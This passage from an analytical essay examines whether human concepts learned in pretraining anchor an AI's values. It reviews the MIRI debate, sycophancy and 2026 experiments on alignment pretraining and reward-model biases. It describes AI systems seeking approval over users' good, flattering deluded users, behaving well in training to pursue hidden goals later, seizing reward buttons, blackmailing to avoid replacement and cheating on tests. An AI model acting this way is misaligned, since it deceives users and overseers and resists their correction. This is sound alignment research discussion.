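Critics have since questioned the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a network wider or deeper can by itself raise its similarity scores. To correct for this, they compared the real scores with scores calculated after shuffling the items so that they no longer corresponded. After the correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but did not match in how far apart they placed them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this. Researchers often compare many layers and keep the best match, and correcting that best match can itself remove the trend, so convergence in overall structure remains an open question.

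Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis can't be assessed until its supporters specify this. Nearly everything matches on a limited sample if they allow almost any linear transformation between two networks, but networks of different widths generally can't match if they require identical distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that kept their trend after the correction differ from those that lost it both in what they compare and in whether they measure neighbourhoods or the whole.

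The network's design may also produce some of the similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), pairs of untrained language models with random parameters scored 0.864 on a standard measure of overall similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. The paper concludes that training makes models less alike, but the scores could equally mean that the raw measure is unreliable, as Gröger and colleagues argued. More importantly, trained models were most alike in how they processed their input, and this similarity didn't extend to their reasoning. A concept, in the sense used here, is for drawing inferences as well as sorting cases, and models that represent their input in similar ways may still draw different conclusions from it.

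Networks can resemble one another without resembling people, but *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found both kinds of similarity. When language models had to infer concepts from context, their internal representations converged on a common structure that predicted human judgements and matched patterns of brain activity. It matters little for premise 1 whether the models converged because they model the same reality or because they all learned from human text. An optimist about anchoring can therefore accept two philosophical critiques, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which reject the inference from similar networks to a single underlying reality.

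The reason a model learned a human concept matters more once training moves beyond human text. The concept should survive extended reinforcement learning on other tasks if it reflects the structure of the world, but it might not if it came only from how people write.

### Concepts that people lack

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it shows some of what a learner can find without human text. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although nothing had rewarded it for playing like a person. This is good evidence for natural abstraction, at least within chess.

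Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the unfamiliar part. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. In a given position, AlphaZero prefers one line of play to others, and each line produces a series of internal states. Schut and colleagues searched for the simplest direction *v* for which

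*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the internal state along the preferred line and *z*⁻ the state along an inferior one. (To capture plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Such a direction is a candidate for the idea behind the plan.

Schut and colleagues next tested whether each candidate concept could help another player. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then checked whether positions from AlphaZero's own games accounted for the concept better than positions from human games did, and dropped 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates.

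Finally, the researchers gave puzzles based on the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters found its move in 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying the solutions, they found it in 24 of 51 new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness in front of the opposing king and later gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a long-term advantage. One grandmaster described an idea from another puzzle as useful but "not natural".

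The study had only four players and no comparison group that solved both sets without a lesson. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set may have been easier, or that the lesson may just have prompted the players to look for strange moves. They also describe the plans as unusual combinations of known ideas, so "new concept" may be too strong. The filter kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, so the study provides little evidence about concepts that were harder to teach. Still, it is good evidence that a network can organise a subject in ways the best human experts had not, even in a game that people have studied for centuries.

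Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar within a single network, a grandmaster-level chess player built as a transformer, the design that language models use. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers, which do more to determine the move. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. Another possible explanation is that the network had already used those concepts by the later layers and no longer kept them in a readable form.

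Unlike AlphaZero, language models start from human text, but their reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming also rewards success and gives no credit for thinking about the problem as a person would. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that strange concepts are unlikely for everyday things like dogs and tables, because a more advanced system may find no better way to pick out dogs than by the features we use. It argues that they are very likely in physics and mathematics, where people also keep replacing their concepts with better ones. It also predicts them in specialised activities, where concepts serve a purpose, as "pawn" does in chess.

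Moral concepts don't fit neatly into this scheme. Honesty, like "pawn", belongs to a human practice, and a system with other purposes would have little reason to invent it. But honesty is also an everyday concept that people use constantly in writing, so a language model has a strong reason to learn it and to keep it for as long as it has to predict or deal with people. The more likely danger is that the model keeps our concept but also acquires others, some of them more useful for earning a high score.

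### The edges of a concept

Agreement with people on ordinary cases rules out some errors. A model that confused honesty with politeness would make frequent mistakes, because blunt truths and polite lies are common. Agreement also gives some reason to expect sensible answers in unfamiliar cases that combine familiar features. If a model's judgements depend on the same dimensions as ours, with similar weights, a strange new animal should be no harder for the model to judge than for us.

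It is less certain that models match human concepts in unusual cases. The invented model scored 0.96 without using colour, and it would disagree with people only when colour decided the answer. Real data can hide a similar difference. Du and colleagues found that three to eight dimensions for each object predicted GPT-3.5's choices almost as well as all 66 did. The other dimensions add very little to the predictions, but one of them could decide an unusual case.

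Even a large random test can miss rare differences between a model's concepts and ours. Suppose a model's concept of honesty differs from ours in one of every 10,000 possible test cases. A random test of 1,000 cases would have about a 90 percent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing the difference completely. Looking for disagreements on purpose is more efficient. *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts* describes how to do this with two similarity tables, one built from features that people had listed and the other expanded with the help of AI. The researchers picked 1,424 triplets for which the tables implied opposite answers, then asked 31 students to judge them. For example, an accordion was closer to a flute than to a geyser in one table, but closer to the geyser in the other. The same method could find the statements on which a model's idea of honesty differs most from ours.

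Some disagreements found this way would not count against the model. One of the data sets that Shani and colleagues used records how sure people are that an item belongs to a category, and people are less sure that a sticking plaster is clothing than that a dress is. In borderline cases like the plaster, a model's answers only need to fall within the range of human answers.

Researchers can look for the edges of a concept only among cases that somebody can describe. They could have compared how people and a model classify fruit, honey and cake, but they could not have included sucralose before anyone had thought of such a sweetener.

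## Knowing what people value and valuing it

Premise 3 is that post-training builds a model's goals out of the concepts it already has. The classic objection is that a model could know exactly what people want and still pursue something else. The objection's slogan comes from Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, which he wrote before joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

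### The genie

Bensinger was answering people who thought that a superintelligent AI could hardly misunderstand its orders. Suppose its makers tell it to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore, one of the sceptics, argued that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would know what its makers meant, because one confused enough to read the order that way would be confused about most other things too.

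Bensinger agreed that the AI would know what people meant, but thought it would learn this too late. He pictured programmers writing a goal into a simple early system, the seed, which then improves itself until it is far cleverer than they are. Because the seed can't yet understand "do what we mean", the programmers have to spell that out in code, and any mistake carries over into the later system. By the time the system understands what they meant, it has no reason to care. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, notes that the system still pursues the goal in its code to the letter, and is indifferent only to what the programmers intended by it.

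Developers of language models don't have to define honesty in code, since pretraining has already given the network a usable idea of it. Bensinger has since said that parts of his essay look false or confusing to him, including the assumption that anyone could write an AI's goals by hand. But the distinction in his title holds, because a language model may understand honesty before post-training starts and still end up valuing something else.

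### A function for judging outcomes

Barnett accepts the distinction, and he says repeatedly that MIRI never expected AI to misunderstand human values. His argument concerns a different task, which MIRI researchers called value identification: producing an explicit function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would. An AI could understand human values without providing this function, because it might lie about them or stay silent. But people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to use such a model as their function and, at least hypothetically, connect it to a system that searches for high-scoring outcomes.

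MIRI researchers had long described this task as hard. In a parable by Yudkowsky, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you wish for her to be further from its centre. You leave her safety out of the wish, so a device that grants it literally may throw her out of the building. In a 2017 talk, Soares borrowed a similar story from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Barnett doubts that models like GPT-4 will fail dramatically at such tasks. He concludes that value identification is easier than MIRI expected, but leaves open whether an AI will care about the values it identifies.

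The MIRI researchers thought this missed their point. In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replies that he had always separated what an AI can predict from what it prefers. The complexity of human wishes matters, he argues, because developers have to get something complicated into the AI's preferences. Getting it into the AI's predictions is much easier and, in his view, barely helps. He compares it to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which would need bearings but is impossible to build for other reasons.

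Bensinger asked what a model adds, since developers could always have asked a person to judge the outcomes. A commenter answered that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision and work from the same information. Soares objected that the test questions were too easy. He argued that knowing to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre is very different from knowing what would still be worth having if a very powerful system pursued it as hard as it could. He doubted that ordinary people can name such a thing directly either.

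The two sides partly mean different things by "human values". Barnett roughly means the judgements people give when asked. Soares and Yudkowsky mean something closer to what people would endorse after long and careful reflection, and they need a version that holds up when a powerful system searches it for loopholes. GPT-4 could match people's ordinary judgements perfectly and still not provide that version. Much of the rest of the dispute is about who predicted what in 2008 or 2016, which Barnett considers far less important than current arguments.

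Yudkowsky also doubts that human text contains the right concepts. He would like a powerful AI to value things like low impact and corrigibility, which is a willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He says these aren't in the training text because people don't have those values. Another participant replied that people do write about them, and that corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". That seems right about the concepts, since a model can learn a concept from people who discuss it without living by it. But the text probably helps a model much less with corrigibility than with honesty, because it contains many people who are honest for their own reasons and very few who are glad to let others rewrite their aims.

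Barnett's proposal is also closer to existing practice than the debate suggests. Stephen McAleese points out in the same discussion that developers can start a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it should contain the language model's knowledge. The reward model would then have human concepts from the start, before it scores any answers in post-training. A model trained on those scores might come to prefer good outcomes, or it might come to prefer whatever the reward model scores highly. Yudkowsky raises a cruder version of this worry. He argues that the function must exist physically somewhere, and if it is a person pressing a button, an AI whose goal is button presses could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button.

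### What feedback can correct

Even if one network learns both facts and aims, pessimists expect the aims to be harder to get right, because factual mistakes hurt a model's performance and unusual preferences need not. A model with wrong ideas about chemistry makes bad predictions about chemistry, and training reduces those errors. Faulty reasoning in one field also tends to cause errors in others, so training in those fields helps correct it too. But an AI that cares only about calculating digits of pi may be just as good at astrophysics as one that cares about people.

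A defender of MIRI's position illustrates this with developers who want an AI to fill the universe with diamond. The AI might end up caring about digits of pi but believe that making diamonds is the best way to get them, perhaps because it has worked out what its programmers want. It would then make diamonds as diligently as the intended AI, so no score would distinguish the two. Training might also partly succeed, producing an AI that likes carbon atoms. An AI that is good at half of all reasoning tasks would benefit from learning the rest, but liking carbon gives it no reason to start liking diamond.

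The commenter 1a3orn replied that developers decide which mistakes post-training penalizes. If half of the training examples reward doing the right thing, training penalizes a wrong preference as much as a wrong fact. Feedback can also complete a value that the model has only half learned. A model that has learned "don't lie" without the exceptions will be penalized when it refuses to lie to Nazis, and so will learn that exception. Barnett and colleagues make the broader claim that "You do get what you train for", because gradient descent acts on the network that produces the behaviour. They compare training to raising a person in a culture where everyone regards lending money at interest as immoral, since that person will very probably grow up to agree.

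This reply works in principle, because nothing about a network protects its preferences from correction, but in practice much depends on who supplies the feedback. Evidence about chemistry is plentiful and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. Preferences get corrected only where somebody judges the behaviour, and only as well as they judge it. Developers also can't let an AI destroy the world in order to train it not to, so for the worst outcomes they have to rely on simulations or milder cases. If an AI keeps learning after its release, it will keep discovering errors in its factual beliefs, but its aims will be corrected only as long as people keep correcting them and the AI can't evade the correction.

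The example of lending at interest also makes the task look easier than it is. A child in that culture hears the verdict from everyone, in words, and usually with reasons. A score shows a model that an answer did well, but not why. Moreover, the upbringing most clearly instils a belief, and people sometimes do things they sincerely believe to be wrong.

One participant in the 2023 discussion asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. If a preference is a steady tendency to choose, we can find out by testing how steady the model's choices are. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly shares MIRI's view of the problem, grants that current models do care about people's preferences and about their own guardrails. But he doubts that this caring is robust, because a model might also care about other things, might have learned to maximise human approval, or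 might stop behaving well once it works on its own for a long time. He would become more hopeful if developers could make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, without filtering the models' inputs and outputs.

### Several concepts that fit the same scores

Many concepts in human text are hard to separate through training, as honesty and a confident tone are, because they nearly always predict the same scores. If people rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness, "good for the user", "approved by the user" and "what a polite expert would say" all predict the ratings fairly well. These are all human concepts, and a model that understands people well will have all three. A model whose goal was approval would therefore satisfy the first three premises of the optimist's argument.

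A more exact version of this problem appears in one of the comments on Barnett's post. Its writer argues that it doesn't matter how simple the intended goal is for a model that already understands the world. What matters is how simple it is compared with the other goals that would score well. As an idealisation, suppose training favours goals that are easy to pick out from what the model knows and that predict the ratings. After *n* ratings, the odds of *G* (good for the user) against *A* (approved by the user) would then be

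log₂(odds) = (*K*ₐ − *K*ᵍ) + Σ log₂[*P*(*r*ᵢ | *G*) / *P*(*r*ᵢ | *A*)],

where *K*ᵍ and *K*ₐ are the numbers of bits it takes to pick out each concept, and the sum runs over the ratings *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. Pretraining might reduce *K*ᵍ from a million bits to 20, which sounds like enormous progress. If it also reduces *K*ₐ to 15, approval still starts ahead by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. (These figures are invented.)

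The same commenter thinks the number of rival goals also matters. An AI with almost any long-term goal might reason that it should behave well in training so that it can pursue the goal later. Each such goal may be improbable, but together they could be more likely than the intended one. An AI would reason this way only if it already planned well beyond its current task, which pretraining alone seems unlikely to make it do. It could come to value "approved by the user" without such planning, so that goal looks like the more pressing rival.

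### Wentworth's narrow window

Wentworth asked in *Alignment By Default* (2020) whether ordinary training might settle on the right concept anyway. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, as the people themselves do, but nobody could use it to set a goal without knowing where in the simulation to look. Concepts can be easier to find in trained networks, some of which have a single neuron, or a single direction in their internal activity, that responds to trees. Wentworth suspected that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, and gave a 70 percent chance that networks trained to predict would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values.

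Any ratings that developers collect are only a proxy for those values. In Wentworth's hopeful scenario, the ratings are too noisy for the model to learn exactly how the raters behave, so it uses its existing concept of human values, which predicts the ratings fairly well. The model would then be using "an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy". This requires data good enough to point towards human values but not so informative that the model learns the rating process instead. Wentworth warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

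The formula gives some idea of how narrow it could be. Suppose "good for the user" starts with a lead of 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, and the two concepts rank the answers differently in one comparison out of every hundred. Suppose also that raters choose the more pleasing answer in 70 percent of these disputed comparisons, and that under each concept, the answer it ranks higher has a 70 percent chance of being chosen. Each disputed comparison then moves the odds towards approval by an average of 0.4 × log₂(0.7/0.3), or about 0.49 bits, so the lead disappears after roughly 2,000 comparisons in total. If both percentages are 55 instead of 70, the lead lasts for about 35,000 comparisons.

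More data of the same kind makes approval more likely to win. The developers would do better to look for the disputed cases and have careful people judge them, since ratings that favour the good answer move the odds the other way just as fast. The calculation therefore gives some reason for optimism, provided that the developers can recognise the disputed cases and know which answer is good.

Wentworth expected most training objectives to be so poor that even a little data would distinguish them from human values. Developers might still find a workable one by trying several and keeping the systems that seem to do what they want, but this also favours systems that merely look good to the developers, which is the same proxy problem. He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that training would use the network's representation of human values, assuming the network has a simple one. His overall estimate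 for the scenario was about 10 percent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long run, when aligned systems would have to help align their successors. If it did happen, he thought it would be close to the best case, because a system with a basically correct idea of human values wouldn't pass on a growing error to each new generation.

Those numbers are one researcher's guesses from two years before ChatGPT. A reader of the essay also raised a problem that applies directly to chatbots. Besides any concept of what people value, a network will have concepts of what various groups *say* they value. Ratings are things people say, so one of those concepts may well fit the ratings better than a concept of what people value.

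### Flattery

Sycophancy, in which chatbots flatter their users, is the best-known case where what people approve of differs from what benefits them. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that current models are learning to do whatever gets a thumbs-up rather than what is good for people, "just as theory has predicted for decades".

They offer two explanations but don't fully separate them. A model might have a simple impulse to flatter, like a squirrel's urge to hoard nuts, or it might want approval. A researcher could tell these apart by testing the model with a user it knows to dislike compliments and rate them poorly. A model that wants approval should stop complimenting this user, while a model with an impulse to flatter might continue. A model that wanted what was good for the user would try to be frank with someone sliding into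 psychosis, even if he enjoyed the flattery. The cases in which chatbots encouraged such users are therefore evidence against a robust concern for the user's good, but they don't show which of the other two explanations is right.

When raters reward flattery, the training data clearly favours approval of the two goals, and a model that flatters has learned what the scores rewarded. This fits the claim by Barnett and colleagues that developers get what they train for, and Wentworth's expectation that most objectives will visibly differ from human values even on a small amount of data. But we can't infer from sycophancy which concept a model would have adopted if the ratings had been accurate.

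Barnett and colleagues list sycophancy among the most plausible future risks from AI. They also say that the harmful behaviours Yudkowsky and Soares list are rare, and that developers make models safer by releasing them, observing problems and fixing those in later versions. They are right that a list of incidents doesn't show how common a behaviour is. But success at fixing flattery would be hard to interpret, because once raters penalise obvious compliments, a model that seeks approval will drop them and keep whatever subtler flattery the raters miss.

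A fall in complaints would therefore be weak evidence that a model had come to care about its users. Comparing what users liked at the time with how things turned out would be more informative. Suppose a chatbot comments on several hundred business plans, and researchers check a year later which comments were accurate. They could then train one model on the users' immediate ratings and another on the later results, and see how each responds to a bad plan whose owner is hoping for praise. If the model trained on results was frank even when this displeased the user, and stayed frank on subjects other than business, that would support premise 3.

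### Concepts that are present but don't steer

Yudkowsky and Soares expect human text to help very little, and in the supplement to their book they compare the situation to monkeys at typewriters. Monkeys asked for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with their typing errors corrected, are vastly more likely to succeed than monkeys asked for all of Shakespeare, but they will still fail. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that human concepts might become part of what drives an AI without determining what it pursues.

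Monkeys typing at random are a poor comparison, because post-training doesn't choose goals at random. Every accurate score on a disputed case makes the intended concept more likely. The two sides disagree about how many such scores a developer can supply and whether they are enough.

The idea of tangled concepts is more persuasive, and it describes flattery rather well. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions is often warm, patient and attentive, so human ideas about kindness clearly affect how it writes. But it lacks the part of kindness that would lead it to tell the user to get some sleep. Researchers can test whether a concept guides a model's choices as well as its words by changing the text about that concept that the model is trained on before post-training, then checking whether its choices change.

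## Experiments on how far pretraining text sets a model's values

Researchers can test Premise 3. If post-training builds a model's goals from what pretraining left in the network, then models pretrained on different text should choose differently even after identical post-training. Several experiments published in 2026 give mixed evidence on this prediction.

### Text about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* reports the most direct test. Researchers trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each and varied the text about AI in their training data. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion more in midtraining. The baseline model trained on ordinary text. For the filtered model, the researchers used keywords to remove documents that discussed AI or showed intelligent machines behaving badly, about 9 percent of the pretraining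 text. The other two models trained on ordinary text plus news stories, lectures, research papers and film plots that AI systems had written for the experiment. These documents made up about 1 percent of the total and showed an AI facing a tempting choice. The AI behaves well in the documents used for one model and badly in those used for the other.

The misalignment score is the percentage of two-option questions on which a model picks the "misaligned" option, the one its developers would not want. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions, using articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. In one question, the model has to design its own successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned option typically offers something that would help with many aims, such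 as more resources or protection from shutdown. The researchers told each model that it was an AI, asked every question in eight formats, half of them with the options reversed, and averaged the results.

The added documents covered only the scenarios in the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. The 1,503 textbook questions therefore test whether the effect extends to scenarios without matching documents. The table also includes two models that received the added documents only in a short final stage after midtraining.

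| Text about AI | Matched questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Matched questions, after post-training | The same, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AI, added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad AI, added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 43% |
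| Good AI, added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Good AI, added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Before post-training, training on text about well-behaved AI cut the score from 45 to 9 percent on the matched questions. It also cut the score from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. Removing text about AI also lowered the score, but by much less.

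The baseline's score of 45 percent is close to the score for guessing, and the order of the options influenced this model more than the others, so the score doesn't mean that the model was inclined to seize power in nearly half the scenarios. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning what people expect of an AI in such a dilemma. The expected answers are easy to identify. GPT-5.2 scored under 1 percent when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent when instructed to answer as a misaligned AI would.

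Adding fiction with friendly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, was much less effective than adding documents written for the test scenarios. The researchers suggest this may be because stories are mostly plot and scenery, but also that the successful documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test. On a standard personality questionnaire, the models barely differed in traits such as agreeableness. These results give little support to the idea that the decency in human stories generally carries over to how a model behaves.

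### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training. They learned to imitate about two million example conversations, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. Before post-training, the model with text about good AI throughout scored 36 points below the baseline on the matched questions. Afterwards, it scored 22 points below.

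The model that read about bad AI throughout training ended up better than the baseline, at 21 percent against 34 percent when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. This result doesn't fit the idea that a model simply copies the behaviour it reads about. The researchers suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make a model easier to train away from it. Models that received the same kind of text only in midtraining or later stayed worse than the baseline.

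OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size whose training predates these documents, also scored low, at 8 percent with the same instruction. The comparison is rough because its developers used different text and different post-training, but it suggests that ordinary methods can do about as well on this test as adding the documents.

The researchers also tested whether later training would undo the effect. Earlier work had suggested that language models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, which is called alignment elasticity. The researchers trained the post-trained models further on about 1.9 million harmless conversations, consisting of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The misalignment scores stayed roughly where post-training had left them. This is good news for developers who want to teach new skills to a well-aligned model, but it is also evidence against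 one version of anchoring, in which pretraining keeps pulling a model back to its original values. The baseline model kept its improvement from post-training, and the model pretrained on text about good AI did not return to the even lower misalignment score it had before post-training.

Harmful training was another matter. The researchers trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment, and it did so in all four models. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model that had read about good AI, now trained on risky financial advice, recommended "absolute censorship". Its pretraining had given it no reliable protection. (One explanation is that narrow training changes which persona the model acts as.)

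These models were small, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. They also left out reinforcement learning, which developers of the leading models use heavily.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, addressed some of these gaps with three training runs that started from the same pretrained model, about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. In the first run, the model trained on 230,000 of the documents about good AI (about 340 million tokens). In the second, it trained on the same number of documents about bad AI, and in the third it skipped this stage. All three models then went through the same imitation training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or exaggerate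 the effect of the documents.

On the original two-option questions, the model trained on text about good AI chose the aligned option most often and the one trained on text about bad AI chose it least often, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, though, and all three models chose the aligned option much more often than the small models had.

The models' ranking largely disappeared on tests less like the documents. The chat tests measured whether the models followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, whether they deceived users in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, and whether they would blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The good-AI and bad-AI models scored about the same on most of these tests. The good-AI model did better on blackmail, but the bad-AI model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both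 did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the models, regardless of how the AI in each document behaved.

The researchers also gave the models tasks in which they could secretly break rules, and programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average results on these agentic tests did not differ significantly.

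This limits what the fall from 45 to 9 percent can show. A tendency that appears when the model picks between two described actions, but not when it has to act, is closer to knowledge of the expected answer than to a preference. The small models may have acquired something more robust, but they are too weak to carry out realistic tasks, so nobody has tested them that way.

OpenAI says its result might be too pessimistic because the company used only one kind of document, perhaps too few of them, and added them after pretraining rather than throughout. The timing probably isn't the whole explanation. In the original experiment, adding 500 million tokens at the end gave a score of 15 percent after post-training, nearly as good as the 13 percent from spreading ten times as many throughout. The size of the model, the reinforcement learning and the choice of tests could all matter, but OpenAI's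 experiment changed all three, so it doesn't show which did.

### Love and freedom in reward models

Pretraining can also affect a model's values indirectly, because developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model. To test whether values carry over, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) compared ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3.

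The researchers used a distinction from psychology between agency, which concerns a person's own goals, and communion, which concerns relationships with others. Psychologists have compiled a dictionary of agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers asked the reward model 54 versions of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing. For each question, the model scored the dictionary words as possible answers, and the researchers ranked the words by score and found the median rank of each group.

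For questions about the best thing, reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those based on Gemma did. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and were reversed for questions about the worst thing. Among the ten highest-scoring answers about the best thing, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both groups favoured love and friendship over personal achievement, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly.

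Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama language models gave to these words, including versions that had been through pretraining only. They also found a way to express the difference between any two language models as a reward. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If the penalty and the reward have equal weight, the ideal result is

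π₂(*y* | *x*) = π₁(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*),

where π₁ is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to question *x*, π₂ is the probability after training, *r* is the reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = log π₂(*y* | *x*) − log π₁(*y* | *x*) + log *Z*(*x*).

The last term is the same for every answer, so the difference in log-probabilities ranks the answers in the same order as the reward. This works even if neither model was trained from the other. The implicit reward is then the one that would turn Gemma into Llama if Gemma were trained on it.

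In practice, the raw difference gives too much importance to answers that neither model would ever produce. Suppose Gemma gives a nonsense word a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁸. The difference in natural logarithms is 9.2, while for a word with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 it is only −1.1. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(*p* + *q*)(log *q* − log *p*),

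where *p* is Gemma's probability and *q* is Llama's. In the invented example, the nonsense word now scores less than a ten-millionth, and the common word scores −0.44. To check the method, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The score correctly picked out all ten.

Of about 85,500 possible answers to the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom", which Llama favoured, scored highest. "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the difference generally grew with model size. The larger models therefore disagreed more about what is best, even if larger networks come to represent the world more similarly, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

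To test whether preference data could remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama, using the same comparisons and settings for both. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank for roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the difference further, and about 100,000 comparisons largely overcame it. The same amount did not close the gap between either model and a reward model based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, although that team's method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

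A likely reason this persists is that people comparing chatbot answers seldom have to choose between love and freedom. Where their ratings favour neither, the value that was ahead after pretraining stays ahead.

Christian and colleagues studied mostly one-word answers and inferred the effect on chatbots from the highest-scoring words. They also compared finished models from different companies, which differ in much more than their training text. The results show that the difference existed by the end of pretraining, but they don't show which documents caused it.

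### How much post-training can overwrite

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, approached the question from the other side by varying the opinions in post-training. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often give different answers. They then built eleven training sets in which the share of examples with one group's answers rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. To measure the result, they used an agreement score:

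agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's most common answer. A score of 0.5 means that the model sided with both groups equally often.

Post-training had a very large effect. After imitation training on the party questions, Llama 3.1 8B's Democratic agreement score ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the training set. On rephrased training questions, models from three families exaggerated the majority view in their training set, so a moderately one-sided training set produced a more one-sided model. On questions outside the training sets, their answers shifted in the same direction but less. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they stayed closer to the actual mix of views in the training set.

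This seems to contradict the finding that reward models keep the leanings of their base models. Different training data may partly explain the discrepancy. Liu and colleagues trained models on rephrased versions of the questions they later asked, whereas the reward models learned from general comparisons that had little to do with love or freedom. *Alignment Pretraining* fits this explanation, because its safety training mostly concerned misuse by users and hardly covered the deception and power-seeking in its test. OpenAI's result fits less well, because its post-training included no safety training, yet the documents had no apparent effect in most of the realistic tests. Perhaps the documents had never had much effect on the model's behavior in those situations.

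The effect of further training also depends on the method. Liu and colleagues retrained models that already had a preference. A second round of imitation, with a roughly even mixture of opinions, brought every model to an agreement score of 0.5. DPO with an even mixture left the models close to where they had started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. No mixture could balance some of the models once their training included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO can strengthen a rare answer only if the model sometimes produces it, which may be why strong preferences survived.

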